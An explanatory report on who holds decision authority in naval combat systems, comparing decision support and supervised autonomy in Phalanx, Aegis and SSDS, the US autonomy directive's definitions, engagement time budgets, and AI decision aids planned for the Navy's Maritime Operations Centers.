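# Who Decides to Fire: AI-Assisted Command and Supervised Autonomy in Naval Systems

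## The basic distinction: advising a human and acting under supervision

A naval combat system combines the sensors, computers and weapons that a warship uses to find ships, aircraft and missiles and, if necessary, fire at them. Its computers can advise the crew or act under supervision. A decision-support system alerts, ranks or recommends, but takes no action until a human orders it. Under supervised autonomy, the system acts by itself within limits that humans have set, while a human monitors it and can stop it. Some equipment can do either, depending on the mode the crew selects. The best-known examples are Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, and Phalanx, a radar-directed gun for last-moment defence.

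The two arrangements differ in who or what holds decision authority, meaning the right and the practical power to determine whether a weapon fires at a given target. An onlooker could easily miss the difference because both can use the same crew, console and missile. The distinction is also independent of how advanced the software is, since a simple rule from the 1980s can fire a gun and an advanced AI model can be limited to giving advice. Most public documents on the subject are American, so most of the vocabulary is too.

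### From detection to firing

*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) sorts the parts of a combat system into three groups. "Detect" components find and follow targets, "control" components identify them and decide whether to engage, and "engage" components schedule and carry out the firing. These functions can be further divided into the steps of the engagement sequence: detect, track, identify, decide, assign a weapon, fire, and assess the result.

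Every step after the first depends on the track, the record that the system keeps of one detected object. A track holds the object's position and velocity, its class (aircraft, cruise missile, debris), its type and, where known, its identity as friend or foe. Crew and computer both work from this record, so a mislabeled airliner can end up as a target even if every later step is carried out correctly. Tracks improve as the object comes closer and the sensors take more measurements, but most weapons need extra radar effort before the track is accurate enough to fire on. The system then compares the track with "doctrine", the stored rules for responding to sensor information. If the decision is to engage, the next step is to find which weapons could defeat the threat and choose among them by stock and likely effect.

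The people who do this work sit in the combat information centre, which the British call the operations room. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) models the eleven-person air-defence team of an Aegis cruiser, based on interviews with five experienced specialists. The modelled cruiser directs air defence for a whole carrier group, so some posts come in pairs, one for the force and one for the ship.

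| Step | What happens | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar, or a receiver tuned to other people's radars, picks up an object | Radar systems controller; electronic warfare control officer |
| Track | The computer joins measurements into a track, and data links share it with other ships | Radar systems controller; tactical information coordinator |
| Identify | The crew interrogates the object electronically, may query or warn it, and classifies it | Identification supervisor; anti-air warfare coordinators; tactical action officers |
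| Decide | An officer determines whether to engage | Force tactical action officer, or the ship's own when it fights alone |
| Assign a weapon | An officer picks the ship and the weapon | Force anti-air warfare coordinator; ship's tactical action officer |
| Fire | An operator launches on orders | Missile systems supervisor |
| Assess | Sensors show whether the target is still there | Radar and electronic warfare operators |

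The team's other two members monitor friendly aircraft and keep the equipment running. The account is two decades old, but the main posts still exist. Naval Aviation News (2025) describes officers qualifying as force anti-air warfare coordinators, and a U.S. Navy course for ships with a recent version of Aegis trains tactical action officers and anti-air warfare coordinators.

A Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, describes an engagement from the viewpoint of the tactical action officer, who is responsible for the ship's weapons in the captain's absence. A receiver picks up a radar emission, and the equipment matches it against a stored library. Long-range radar finds the source, which turns out to be an attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. When the aircraft's radar stops searching and locks on to a single target, the officer judges under the rules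 of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may shoot) that the aircraft has hostile intent. The officer selects a surface-to-air missile, a computer calculates where it should meet the target, and the officer authorises release. Machines handle most of the detection and calculation, but one person judges intent, chooses the weapon and gives the order to fire.

That scenario has a single aircraft and several minutes to spare. Raids are harder, and Bath gives a simplified formula for them. If each layer of defence destroys a target with probability P<sub>K</sub>, there are N<sub>L</sub> layers and N<sub>T</sub> attackers, and every event is independent, the chance of destroying the whole raid is [1 − (1 − P<sub>K</sub>)<sup>N<sub>L</sub></sup>]<sup>N<sub>T</sub></sup>. With five missiles and a 70 per cent chance per layer, one layer stops all five about 17 per cent of the time, and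 three layers do so about 87 per cent of the time. But three layers against five missiles can mean fifteen engagements in a short time, and a person or a machine has to start each one. Calfee and Rowe warn that modern missiles can arrive faster than a crew can communicate and react, but also that full automation would be dangerous because conditions at sea vary so much.

### Four places for a human decision

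A human can take part in the decision to fire in four ways. The most direct is to choose each target, as the officer in the training scenario does. The computer can also propose a target, and perhaps a weapon, and wait for a human to approve. With a veto, the system goes ahead unless a human stops it. Finally, a human can set rules for a whole class of situations before any particular target appears.

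In Aegis, such a rule is called a doctrine statement. Calfee and Rowe describe one type, Auto-Special, which crews use against fast anti-ship missiles very close to the ship. The combat system automatically fires missiles at a contact once it meets the specifications that humans have entered. This is meant to reduce reaction time and human error. In the Navy specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, manually entered doctrine likewise serves to "adjust and select automated system reactions". Rules are often combined with vetoes, so a crew that has set a rule may still be able to interrupt the action it triggers.

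Approval and veto can look almost identical on a screen, with the same track and the same two buttons, but they differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond because of distraction, overload or a failed link. Under approval the ship holds fire, which risks letting a missile through, whereas under a veto it fires, which risks shooting down an airliner or a friendly aircraft. A slow decision delays the defence under approval, while under a veto it uses up the time available for preventing a mistake.

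This suggests a practical test for any system: what does it do if nobody responds?

A collision alarm and a display that ranks incoming threats are both decision support, because neither steers the ship or fires a weapon if the crew doesn't respond. The alarm keeps sounding while the ship holds its course. The Navy's *Division Officer Training* gives much the same task to a human watchstander, who reports when a risk of collision exists, but the rudder doesn't turn until someone gives the order. The display may reorder its list every second and put the right missile at the top, but no weapon moves until the crew acts. An automatic gun such as Phalanx has its own radar and fire control, and when the crew has set it to engage by itself, it fires without further action from them.

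The test applies to a mode rather than a product, since the same gun in manual mode would not fire without a human command. To show who holds decision authority, the test also has to be applied to a target that nobody has chosen. If an officer has already selected an aircraft and left the computer to time the shot, the launch will follow without further human input, even though a human chose the target.

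### Autonomy belongs to a function

It makes more sense to ask which jobs a machine has taken over than whether a whole ship is autonomous. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device's independent performance of a function that a human used to perform. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates four functions of a weapon system: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A human picks the target for a precision-guided munition, which then moves and detonates by itself. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets through motion detectors but does not move or fire autonomously.

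An uncrewed surface vessel, a boat or ship with no one aboard, may cross an ocean and avoid traffic without help and still be unable to fire a weapon by itself. It may have no weapon, or its weapon may fire only when a person ashore orders it to. A destroyer with hundreds of people on board, however, can carry a gun that selects and engages targets by itself. American policy also distinguishes the vessel from its weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, and covers armed platforms even when their operators are on board.

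### The American definitions and the "loop"

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no further action from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision dropped "human" before "operator". This changes little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

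The semi-autonomous category is broad. The machine may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile to the target, provided that an operator keeps control over selection. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels can count as a specific target group, but "enemy frigates" would not, because the directive excludes classes and types of target. A doctrine statement set in advance to trigger fire on any fast, low, incoming track describes a class. Under the directive's wording, a system that fires on such a rule is therefore acting as an autonomous weapon, even though a human wrote the rule, activated it and is watching the screen.

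Public debate mostly uses shorter terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to a "human in the loop", operator-supervised weapons to a "human on the loop", and fully autonomous weapons to a "human out of the loop". These terms work as shorthand for approval, supervision with a veto, and neither, but the match is loose in several places.

The loop phrases suggest three separate levels, but the directive treats supervised weapons as a subtype of autonomous ones. "In the loop" also suggests that a human approves each shot, but an operator who selects a flotilla has made one decision that may cover many shots. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation and the tanks have scattered by the time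 it arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one as the "selected" group, and a flotilla that splits up would raise the same problem. "On the loop" implies that somebody is paying attention, but the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon by what its design allows, so a weapon can meet the definition while the operator is looking elsewhere.

Officials also use the phrase more broadly than any of these definitions would support. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a Pentagon official says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". According to the same report, revised targeting doctrine approved that April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The directive may also change. Just Security reported in July 2026 that a presidential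 memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to update it, but no new text appears to be public, and the 2023 definitions remain in use.

### Scales of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out what became the standard ten-level scale of automation. At level one the human does everything, and at level ten the computer decides and acts while ignoring the human. The step from level five to level six matters most here. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Approval and veto are next to each other on the scale, which helps explain why people confuse them, but the no-response test separates them because a computer that gets no response acts at level six and not at level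 five.

A single scale has the same weakness as the phrase "autonomous ship". Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), each with its own level. A warship might be almost fully automatic in the first two, advisory in the third and manual in the fourth. They also argued that automation replaces part of the human's work and changes the rest. An officer who used to build a picture from raw radar returns now checks one that a computer has built, which is a different skill.

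### Delegating by veto among humans

Navies already used vetoes to supervise human officers. In command by negation, a practice most common in the US Navy, subordinates act on their own initiative and report what they are doing, and the superior intervenes only to forbid an action. An officer announces an intention "UNODIR", short for "unless otherwise directed", and proceeds, taking the superior's silence as consent.

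Distance and workload explain why navies let subordinates act subject to a commander's veto. The practice began inside individual ships, where a captain could easily watch and talk to the officers involved. Fleets kept tighter central control for longer because their communications were too poor for anything looser. In the 1970s and 1980s, communications improved, while airborne radar, undersea listening arrays and satellites began to produce more information than one commander could absorb. Fleet commanders responded by handing whole areas of warfare, such as air defence, to subordinates while keeping a right of veto. The practice has known drawbacks. Senior commanders with plentiful information are tempted to meddle, and an action that makes sense for one ship can escalate a crisis for everyone.

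A naval officer may therefore find a supervised weapon natural, since it resembles a subordinate with standing permission. But a subordinate officer also understands the commander's purpose, can notice when a situation is strange in a way the orders didn't cover, explains the intention beforehand and answers for the result. An automatic gun applies its criteria, and people may have only a few seconds to object. Command by negation works because superiors are informed when they choose not to object, and whether that is true of a human watching a machine must be determined case by case.

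### Capability, permission and contribution

Arguments about particular systems often fail to distinguish between what a system can do, what its users permit it to do, and what the human beside it actually contributes.

A weapon may be able to do more than it is permitted to do, as with the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. According to Just Security, the drone can run an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each engagement. By that account, a weapon that could act autonomously was being used as a semi-autonomous one. A commander can change this without new hardware by relaxing the requirement for operator approval.

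How much the human contributes is harder to determine. In a statement quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, the US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons said that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". That operator is still formally in the loop, because nothing fires without approval. The delegation added that automation can be a means of exercising judgement. This has some merit, since a captain who spends an afternoon deciding which tracks should trigger automatic fire may put more thought into the outcome than an operator with five seconds to approve a recommendation. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, accept that judgement shifts to design and policy as autonomy grows, but they consider the loss of deliberation at the moment of action serious and passive monitoring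 insufficient. *Supervisory Control Systems* (National Research Council, 1983) had already described automated workplaces whose operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Each of the three requires different evidence. Technical manuals can show what a system is able to do. What it is permitted to do depends on orders and rules of engagement, some of which are classified, as Firlej and Taeihagh point out. Determining what the human contributes requires watching crews at their consoles, or reconstructing afterwards what they saw and how much time they had.

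## Technical manuals: how warship defences switch between recommending and firing

Navy manuals and engineers' papers describe several warship defences that recommend a shot in one mode and fire it in another. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that Phalanx and Aegis have for decades been able to engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot, although people often argue about autonomous weapons as if they did not yet exist.

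### Phalanx

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre Gatling gun that shares a mount with its own search and tracking radars. The US Navy developed it in the late 1970s to destroy anti-ship missiles that got past a ship's other defences. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, calls it essentially a stand-alone weapon and lists two modes for use against aircraft and missiles, automatic and manual.

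In automatic mode, the Phalanx computer program identifies the threat, opens fire and checks whether the target has been destroyed. In manual mode, the program identifies the threat and shows a "recommend fire" indication, and an operator fires the gun from a panel in the combat information centre or from a second, local panel. Phalanx is thus decision support in manual mode and supervised autonomy in automatic mode.

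Even in manual mode, the operator has little time to disagree. If the gun opened fire at 2 kilometres, for example, a missile flying at 300 metres per second would be less than 7 seconds from the ship, and one flying at 850 metres per second less than 2.5 seconds. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a Navy article, describes these weapons as made for automated responses faster than human reaction. An operator who spots a mistake can take the gun out of automatic mode but cannot recall rounds already fired. The choice of mode matters more against slower targets. The U.S. Navy lists small fast boats, helicopters and drones among the targets of the current version, and some of these approach slowly enough for a person to look and think before firing.

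### Who may select automatic mode

An operator can change the mode at a console, but permission comes from higher in the chain of command. Slides from a Navy officers' course, kept online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cite a 1994 tactical note and set out three "weapon postures" for a ship. FAS's *Weapon Posture 3* describes the most restrictive, in which the crew removes the firing devices, the captain keeps them, and the ammunition stays locked up. Leaving that posture may take several hours. FAS's *Weapon Posture 1* describes the least restrictive, in which the firing devices are in place and the fire-control system may be in "auto track/auto engage at command discretion". Even then, nobody can fire until an operator switches the system to another mode, a tactical one, so the word "auto" on a panel does not prove that a weapon is ready to fire.

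The Navy introduced the postures to prevent accidental firings, after an incident involving the carrier *Saratoga*. A commander above the ship can direct its posture. The captain can ask to change it, and FAS's *Transition Between Weapon Postures* records that no superior had ever overruled a captain who raised a ship's readiness under threat.

Within the posture, the captain writes battle orders, the standing instructions for fighting the ship. FAS's *Battle Orders* lists equipment modes among their minimum contents and tells captains to use them to state how much freedom the tactical action officer has to release weapons. Authority thus runs from the operational commander to the captain, then to the tactical action officer, and then to the person at the panel. The slides are about thirty years old and today's battle orders are not public, so the names and details may have changed.

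### The Ship Self-Defense System

The Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) links the radars and weapons of American ships that lack Aegis, mainly aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, counts six variants of the current model, each for a particular class of ship. The crew can use SSDS as an aid that at most displays "recommend engage", or as an automatic weapon system that fires missiles and guns, jams enemy radars and launches decoys.

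Officers choose between these uses with doctrine statements like those in Aegis, and assign each statement to a sector around the ship. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) includes an example whose main entries cover the Rolling Airframe Missile (a small missile for close defence), Phalanx and decoys.

| Condition or setting | Rolling Airframe Missile | Phalanx | Decoys |
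|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of track | Air | Air | Air |
| Identity threshold | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Minimum speed | 500 knots | 500 knots | None entered |
| Source of track | Radar | Radar | Any |
| Tactical response | Normal | Sensitive | Normal |
| Automation level | Automatic | Automatic | Semi-automatic |
| Missiles authorised | 2 | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A ship with this rule in force would fire missiles and bullets by itself at a fast air track but wait for a human before using decoys. One combat system can therefore use some defences automatically while waiting for approval to use others. As written, the identity threshold also appears to let the ship fire on a track that nobody has declared hostile, provided that the track meets the other conditions.

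The "tactical response" entry controls how strong the evidence must be that a track is real. Radars pick up waves, land and jamming as well as missiles, so SSDS gives every track a quality score, the base-10 logarithm of the expected number of hours between false tracks of that kind. A radar that produces one such false track every 24 hours gives a new track a score of log<sub>10</sub>(24), or about 1.38. Each further detection raises the score and each miss lowers it. When the score passes the threshold and the track meets the other conditions, SSDS orders the engagement. Engineers fixed the thresholds in the software, and the ship's officers choose between settings such as "Normal" and "Sensitive". On "Sensitive", SSDS fires sooner, with a slightly higher chance of error.

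Prengaman and colleagues also give the false-alarm rates that the Navy's ship-defence community generally accepts. Operators may receive one false initial alert every 24 hours and one false recommendation to fire every *x* hours, where *x* is classified. For automatic fire, which needs no one's approval, the accepted rate is one false alarm every 10*x* hours for Phalanx. For missiles it is one every 100*x* hours, a hundredth of the rate accepted for recommendations.

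*SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) shows an exception that weakens the safeguard when time is shortest. A "quick reaction" setting for automatic fire uses the same threshold as a recommendation, so the ship fires on evidence that would otherwise have produced only a recommendation.

The score measures whether an object is really there, not whether it is hostile, so an airliner would score very well. Prengaman and colleagues treat firing at a friendly or harmless aircraft as a separate and "very serious" problem, and solving it depends on automatic identification. SSDS therefore sends electronic friend-or-foe challenges to targets it is about to engage. It aims to send at least three if there is time, spaced so that a patch of poor reception can't block them all.

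The clearest account of what people do after entering the rules is an imagined battle that Whitely (2001) paraphrases from a planning document in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*. Tactical action officers on three amphibious ships enter their doctrine, following their commander's instructions. Later, an aircraft leaves civil air traffic and launches missiles. The system alerts the officers, who assess the targets, engage in semi-automatic mode and switch to full automatic for the last kills. One ship, cut off from the data link, survives because its SSDS fires by itself at a missile that got past the other ships.

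In the story, human involvement shrinks over a fight of less than five minutes. Officers can watch the rules and their changing status throughout, but Prengaman and colleagues concede that automatic engagement leaves "little or no time for intervention". Tests showed that SSDS doesn't need anyone to intervene, as it engaged supersonic targets in fully automatic mode on a remotely controlled ship with no one aboard.

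### Aegis

Aegis crews write doctrine statements to control weapons, but they also use them to manage the programs that run the radar and the command-and-decision functions, according to *Fire Control Systems*, another Navy training text. Some statements can launch a missile, while others may affect only the radar. One can therefore tell little about decision authority from the presence of doctrine in the computer without knowing which actions it triggers.

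Official public descriptions of Aegis do not include a clear list of modes like the one for Phalanx, so the range of modes has to be pieced together from several sources. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the Navy specification for combat-system manuals, treats manual operation as the basic case and requires manuals to describe semi-automatic and automatic operation as alternatives where they exist. In *The shield of the fleet*, a Navy account of Aegis, Watermolen (2025) describes an arrangement near the manual end, in which operators select a weapon and the computer calculates when to fire and where the missile should meet the target. Auto-Special, the rule Calfee and Rowe described for fast missiles close to the ship, is at the automatic end.

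The ship's officers decide how far the system goes from recommending action to firing on its own. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*, Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, says that the system could in theory have run fully autonomously from the start, and that its use depends on how much crews trust it. Newer software gives the operator probabilities and reasons for its choices. Operators who disagree can stop an action through command by negation.

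Calabrese also said that there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop". The two statements are hard to reconcile in the worst case, because an operator with no time to approve a shot has hardly more time to read the reasons for it and object. The veto is more credible against a slow aircraft at long range, or against one bad rule that the crew notices before a raid begins. Calabrese's company sells the automation, which is a reason to be cautious about the praise, but less reason to doubt the admission that people are too slow.

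### The same arrangement in other navies

The Royal Navy also uses Phalanx. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, Watts notes that Britain rotates the guns between warships and support vessels, and that a British doctrine publication, since withdrawn, called Phalanx "automated". Under the American directive's wording, the same gun in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, though American policy exempts such ship defences from its special senior review. A country that calls the gun automated can therefore say it has no autonomous weapons, even though its ally can class the same gun as one.

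Goalkeeper, a Dutch 30-millimetre gun, works on the same principle. It can search for a target, track it, fire and move on to the next without an operator's help. Much less public information is available about who may select its modes than for Phalanx.

European navies also helped shape the rule-based approach. Between 1987 and 1991, engineers from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain worked with Americans on a NATO design for defending ships. According to Prengaman and colleagues, the studies proposed an agile short-range missile governed by "automated rules of engagement defined by doctrine". No joint system followed, but the participants used the results in Dutch and German frigates, in Britain's Type 45 destroyer and in SSDS. By 2015, according to the *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper*, at least 30 countries had defences with human-supervised autonomous modes for attacks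 too fast for a person to handle.

### The time budget

The case for automatic fire is mostly arithmetic. A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. From a height *h*, the distance to the horizon is about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. Radar waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere, and engineers allow for this by using a radius four-thirds of the real one. With *h* in metres, the distance in kilometres comes to 4.12√*h*. The radar and the missile each have a horizon, so the two distances add up. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres:

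4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 27.6 km

At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 850 metres per second, it takes a little over 32 seconds. Prengaman and colleagues published an example that allows even less time, with a horizon of 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) and a missile travelling half a nautical mile per second. The defenders then have 20 seconds, of which a typical manual decision takes 15 by the paper's figures.

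The whole engagement sequence has to fit into this time, and tracking alone can take a good part of it. Thomas and colleagues describe ships' radars that return to the same spot every 2, 4 or 5 seconds. Ordinary surveillance software may require four contacts in seven passes before it declares a track, while the faster self-defence methods need one to three. Three contacts on a 4-second radar take up to 12 seconds, because the missile may cross the horizon just after the beam has passed.

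The other entries below are round assumptions for illustration and don't describe any particular ship. Identification and weapon assignment take 5 seconds. The defending missile averages 600 metres per second and must hit the attacker at least 3 kilometres away, so it flies for 5 seconds. The defence also loses the time the attacker would need to cover those last 3 kilometres.

| Use of the time | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
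|---|---|---|
| Horizon to ship | 92 s | 32.5 s |
| Detect and track | 12 s | 12 s |
| Identify and assign a weapon | 5 s | 5 s |
| Defending missile's flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Attacker's last 3 km | 10 s | 3.5 s |
| Left for the decision to fire | 60 s | 7 s |

If a manual decision takes 15 seconds, there is time to approve firing at the slower missile but not the faster one. On these assumptions, the fastest missile that leaves enough time for approval travels at about 665 metres per second, roughly twice the speed of sound. A radar that turned every 2 seconds and needed only two contacts would save 8 seconds. That would leave 15 seconds against the faster missile, enough for one decision but not for a second shot if the first missed.

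Several missiles arriving together can leave too little time for approval, even when they are slow. At 15 seconds per decision, an officer can make only four decisions in a row in 60 seconds. The raid in the previous section, with five missiles and three layers of defence, could require fifteen engagements, which would take 225 seconds to approve one by one. Approving each target once and leaving the repeat shots to the computer would still take 75 seconds. Several officers could divide the work. One officer could also approve the raid as a group, but would then no longer be judging each shot.

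These limits apply to a ship that relies on its own radar against low-flying missiles. A ship can detect a high-flying aircraft from much farther away, and another ship may detect the attacker sooner and pass on the data. Near the coast, clutter from land forces the software to collect more contacts before it treats a track as reliable, which leaves less time for every later step.

The time for a veto is also limited, though in a different way. Thomas and colleagues show a track's quality rising past one threshold for the alert, a second for the recommendation and a third for normal automatic fire. The operator's warning time is how long the track takes to rise from the first threshold to the third. Good sensors shorten this time, which improves the defence but gives the operator less time to object. With the quick-reaction setting, the second and third thresholds are the same, so the system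 would recommend firing and fire at the same moment.

### Weapons that find their target after launch

In all these systems, the crew can intervene until the weapon leaves the ship. Some weapons, however, do part of the target selection after launch, as the Rolling Airframe Missile does on a small scale. Thomas and colleagues explain that in one mode, the ship launches the missile towards the target and it flies without sensing the target until its infrared seeker begins to search. The seeker scans in a circle or a flattened loop, and SSDS sizes the pattern according to how uncertain the target's position is. Widening the pattern increases the chance that it will contain the target, but also that it will contain something else. Whitely calls the missile "fire-and-forget" because it relies on the ship's aim and, after launch, its own guidance.

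The gap is much longer for a missile fired at a distant ship. At 300 metres per second, a 300-kilometre flight lasts 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. A warship making 30 knots can travel about 15 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 700 square kilometres, which may also contain merchant ships. A target-discriminating seeker therefore has to find ships and compare what it senses, such as radar emissions or an infrared outline, with stored descriptions of the intended target.

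The American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile uses sensors to identify its target. *Future Combat Operations*, a marketing page from BAE Systems, which makes one of the sensors, says the missile has "semi-autonomous guidance" and identifies targets precisely, but doesn't explain how it chooses between two similar ships. "Semi-autonomous" is defensible under the American directive if an operator has selected a particular ship or group and the seeker only finds it again. The term fits less well if the operator has supplied a search area and a type of ship. The hardware may be identical in both cases, and the difference is in the order the crew gave before launch.

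Without a working data link, the crew cannot change that order afterwards, so it is of little use to ask what happens if nobody responds. The human decision is to choose the target, the search area and the moment of launch, and to judge what else might sail through that area.

CAPTOR (short for "encapsulated torpedo"), an American Cold War mine, widened the gap between human decision and attack even further. It was moored in deep water, where it listened for submarines and was designed to ignore surface ships. When it detected a suitable target, it released a torpedo that hunted the submarine with its own sonar. People chose the minefield and the kind of target, possibly months earlier, but no operator monitored the particular submarine or could veto the attack. A supervised Phalanx allows more human control than this 1970s mine did, though Phalanx comes up far more often in arguments about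 autonomy.

### What the manuals leave out

Manuals don't record how often crews use automatic modes, and crews have reasons to avoid them. Prengaman and colleagues warn that firing at false tracks immediately reduces a commander's confidence and may keep a ship from operating in automatic mode at all. A defence designed to fire automatically could then spend most of its service life only recommending when to fire. The opposite can also happen if a crew under strain leaves on a sensitive setting that it meant to use for an hour.

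Practice also differs between fleets and ships. FAS's *Battle Group Operations* shows the Fifth Fleet, which covers the Middle East, using the least restrictive posture for air and surface warfare and a stricter one for undersea warfare. According to the battle-orders slide, the tactical manual for a class of ship will not always be accurate for a captain's own vessel, and captains should write down the differences. To establish who held decision authority on a given day, one would need that ship's battle orders, the doctrine statements in force and a record of which modes the crew had selected. Navies rarely release any of these unless something has gone wrong.

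## Programme documents: AI that advises naval commanders

Manuals describe equipment that a navy already owns. For newer software that advises commanders, most of the public evidence comes from programme documents, such as requests to industry, strategies, research summaries and officials' remarks at conferences. These are better evidence of what a navy wants a system to do than of what the system actually does, because their purpose is often to attract bids, money or support.

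### Maritime Operations Centers

Much of the American effort concerns the Maritime Operations Centers (MOCs), the ten headquarters from which the U.S. Navy's fleet commanders direct forces over wide areas. A MOC usually has more time than a ship's combat information centre. Its staff may spend hours deciding where to send a destroyer, while the destroyer's crew may have seconds to deal with a missile. But MOCs are also involved in the use of weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *DIU helping Navy get new AI capabilities for maritime operations centers* (2025), Admiral Lisa Franchetti, then head of the Navy, wrote that the service should treat them "as the weapons systems they are". She wanted them certified by 2027 in several functions, including "fires", the military term for attacking targets with missiles, guns or other weapons.

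Officials have given different impressions of how much the Navy's Maritime Operations Centers (MOCs) already use AI. In April 2026, Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner said that AI was sorting large volumes of data, generating courses of action (alternative plans for a commander), and providing "machine-level autonomy", in which machines exchanged data to run rapid, automated sequences of events (GovCIO Media & Research, *Inside the Navy’s Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers*, 2026). At the same conference, Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza spoke of the human-machine team that the Navy will create "as we integrate AI into the MOCs" (Taylor, *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*, 2026). Three months later, *Why the Navy Wants AI & Other Advanced Tech in MOCs* (Collins, 2026) still described the Navy as looking into integrating AI into the centers.

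Some of the ten MOCs probably run some tools, but a standard set has probably not reached all of them. That would fit BryerJoyner's description of how small teams solve a problem for one fleet commander and the Navy then assesses how to spread the solution.

### From sensor data to an order

No programme covers the whole path from sensor data to a commander's order, but the functions several of them describe fit together. Suppose a small ship leaves port, switches off the transponder that broadcasts its identity, and heads for a strait where warships are escorting tankers. A commander will eventually see a short list of options, which software can shape at five points.

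Data fusion software works out whether a satellite image, a radar contact and an entry in a sailor's watch log describe one vessel or several. In May 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software of this kind under a programme called SAILS. DefenseScoop lists "track confidence scoring" among the features it wanted, which means a figure for how far to trust each track. The software matches and weights the reports before an officer sees the track, and a wrong match could give a ship another vessel's history.

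SAILS was also meant to produce alerts when a score passed a threshold. An anomaly detector compares a ship's behaviour with normal traffic and notifies the watch if the difference is large enough. The threshold therefore determines which vessels get a person's attention. A ship that scores just below it is ignored without anyone having decided to ignore it.

The *PMW120 Overview Tearsheet* (PMW 120, 2026), a summary from a Navy programme office, describes a system called Horizon that assesses threats, displays risk and gives commanders "actionable recommendations". Ranking threats requires a prior view of what makes a vessel dangerous, such as its speed, heading and likely weapons, and of how much each factor counts. It may also rest on assumptions about the enemy. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023), a British government research summary, describes a program called Red Mirror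 that marks the area where a submarine is likely to be. Red Mirror assumes that the submarine has detected the ship and is passing through, shadowing, attacking or withdrawing. The model does not cover a submarine that has not detected the ship, and an officer looking at the marked area would need to know that.

The fourth step, weapon-target pairing, can be written as a sum. Suppose that threat *i* endangers something worth V<sub>i</sub>, that n<sub>i</sub> defending missiles go to that threat, and that each has an independent chance *p* of destroying it. The expected loss is then

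Σ V<sub>i</sub>(1 − p)<sup>n<sub>i</sub></sup>

and the software looks for the allocation that makes this total smallest. Say the small ship fires two missiles, one at an aircraft carrier and one at a tanker, and the defenders have three missiles left, each with a 70 per cent chance of success. The tanker counts as 1. The values in this example are invented.

| Missiles defending carrier / tanker | Expected loss if the carrier counts as 10 | Expected loss if the carrier counts as 20 |
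|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 | 3.09 | 6.09 |
| 2 / 1 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| 3 / 0 | 1.27 | 1.54 |

With the carrier's value set at 10, the software recommends defending both ships. At 20, it recommends leaving the tanker undefended. The recommendation changes at about 11. An officer who sees only "three missiles, first target" could approve the recommendation without learning that it leaves the tanker undefended because of a value entered beforehand.

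The U.S. Navy wants to make such calculations across whole groups of ships. Its planned Integrated Combat System would replace the separate versions of Aegis and SSDS with a single software suite. In C4ISRNET's *How the US Navy is creating the nirvana of one combat system* (2023), Rear Admiral Fred Pyle describes combat systems on several ships jointly calculating a best course of action based on the ships' locations, missile stocks and other factors. Decision aids would then help people choose quickly. The recommendation a captain receives might therefore already account for which ship can best spare a missile.

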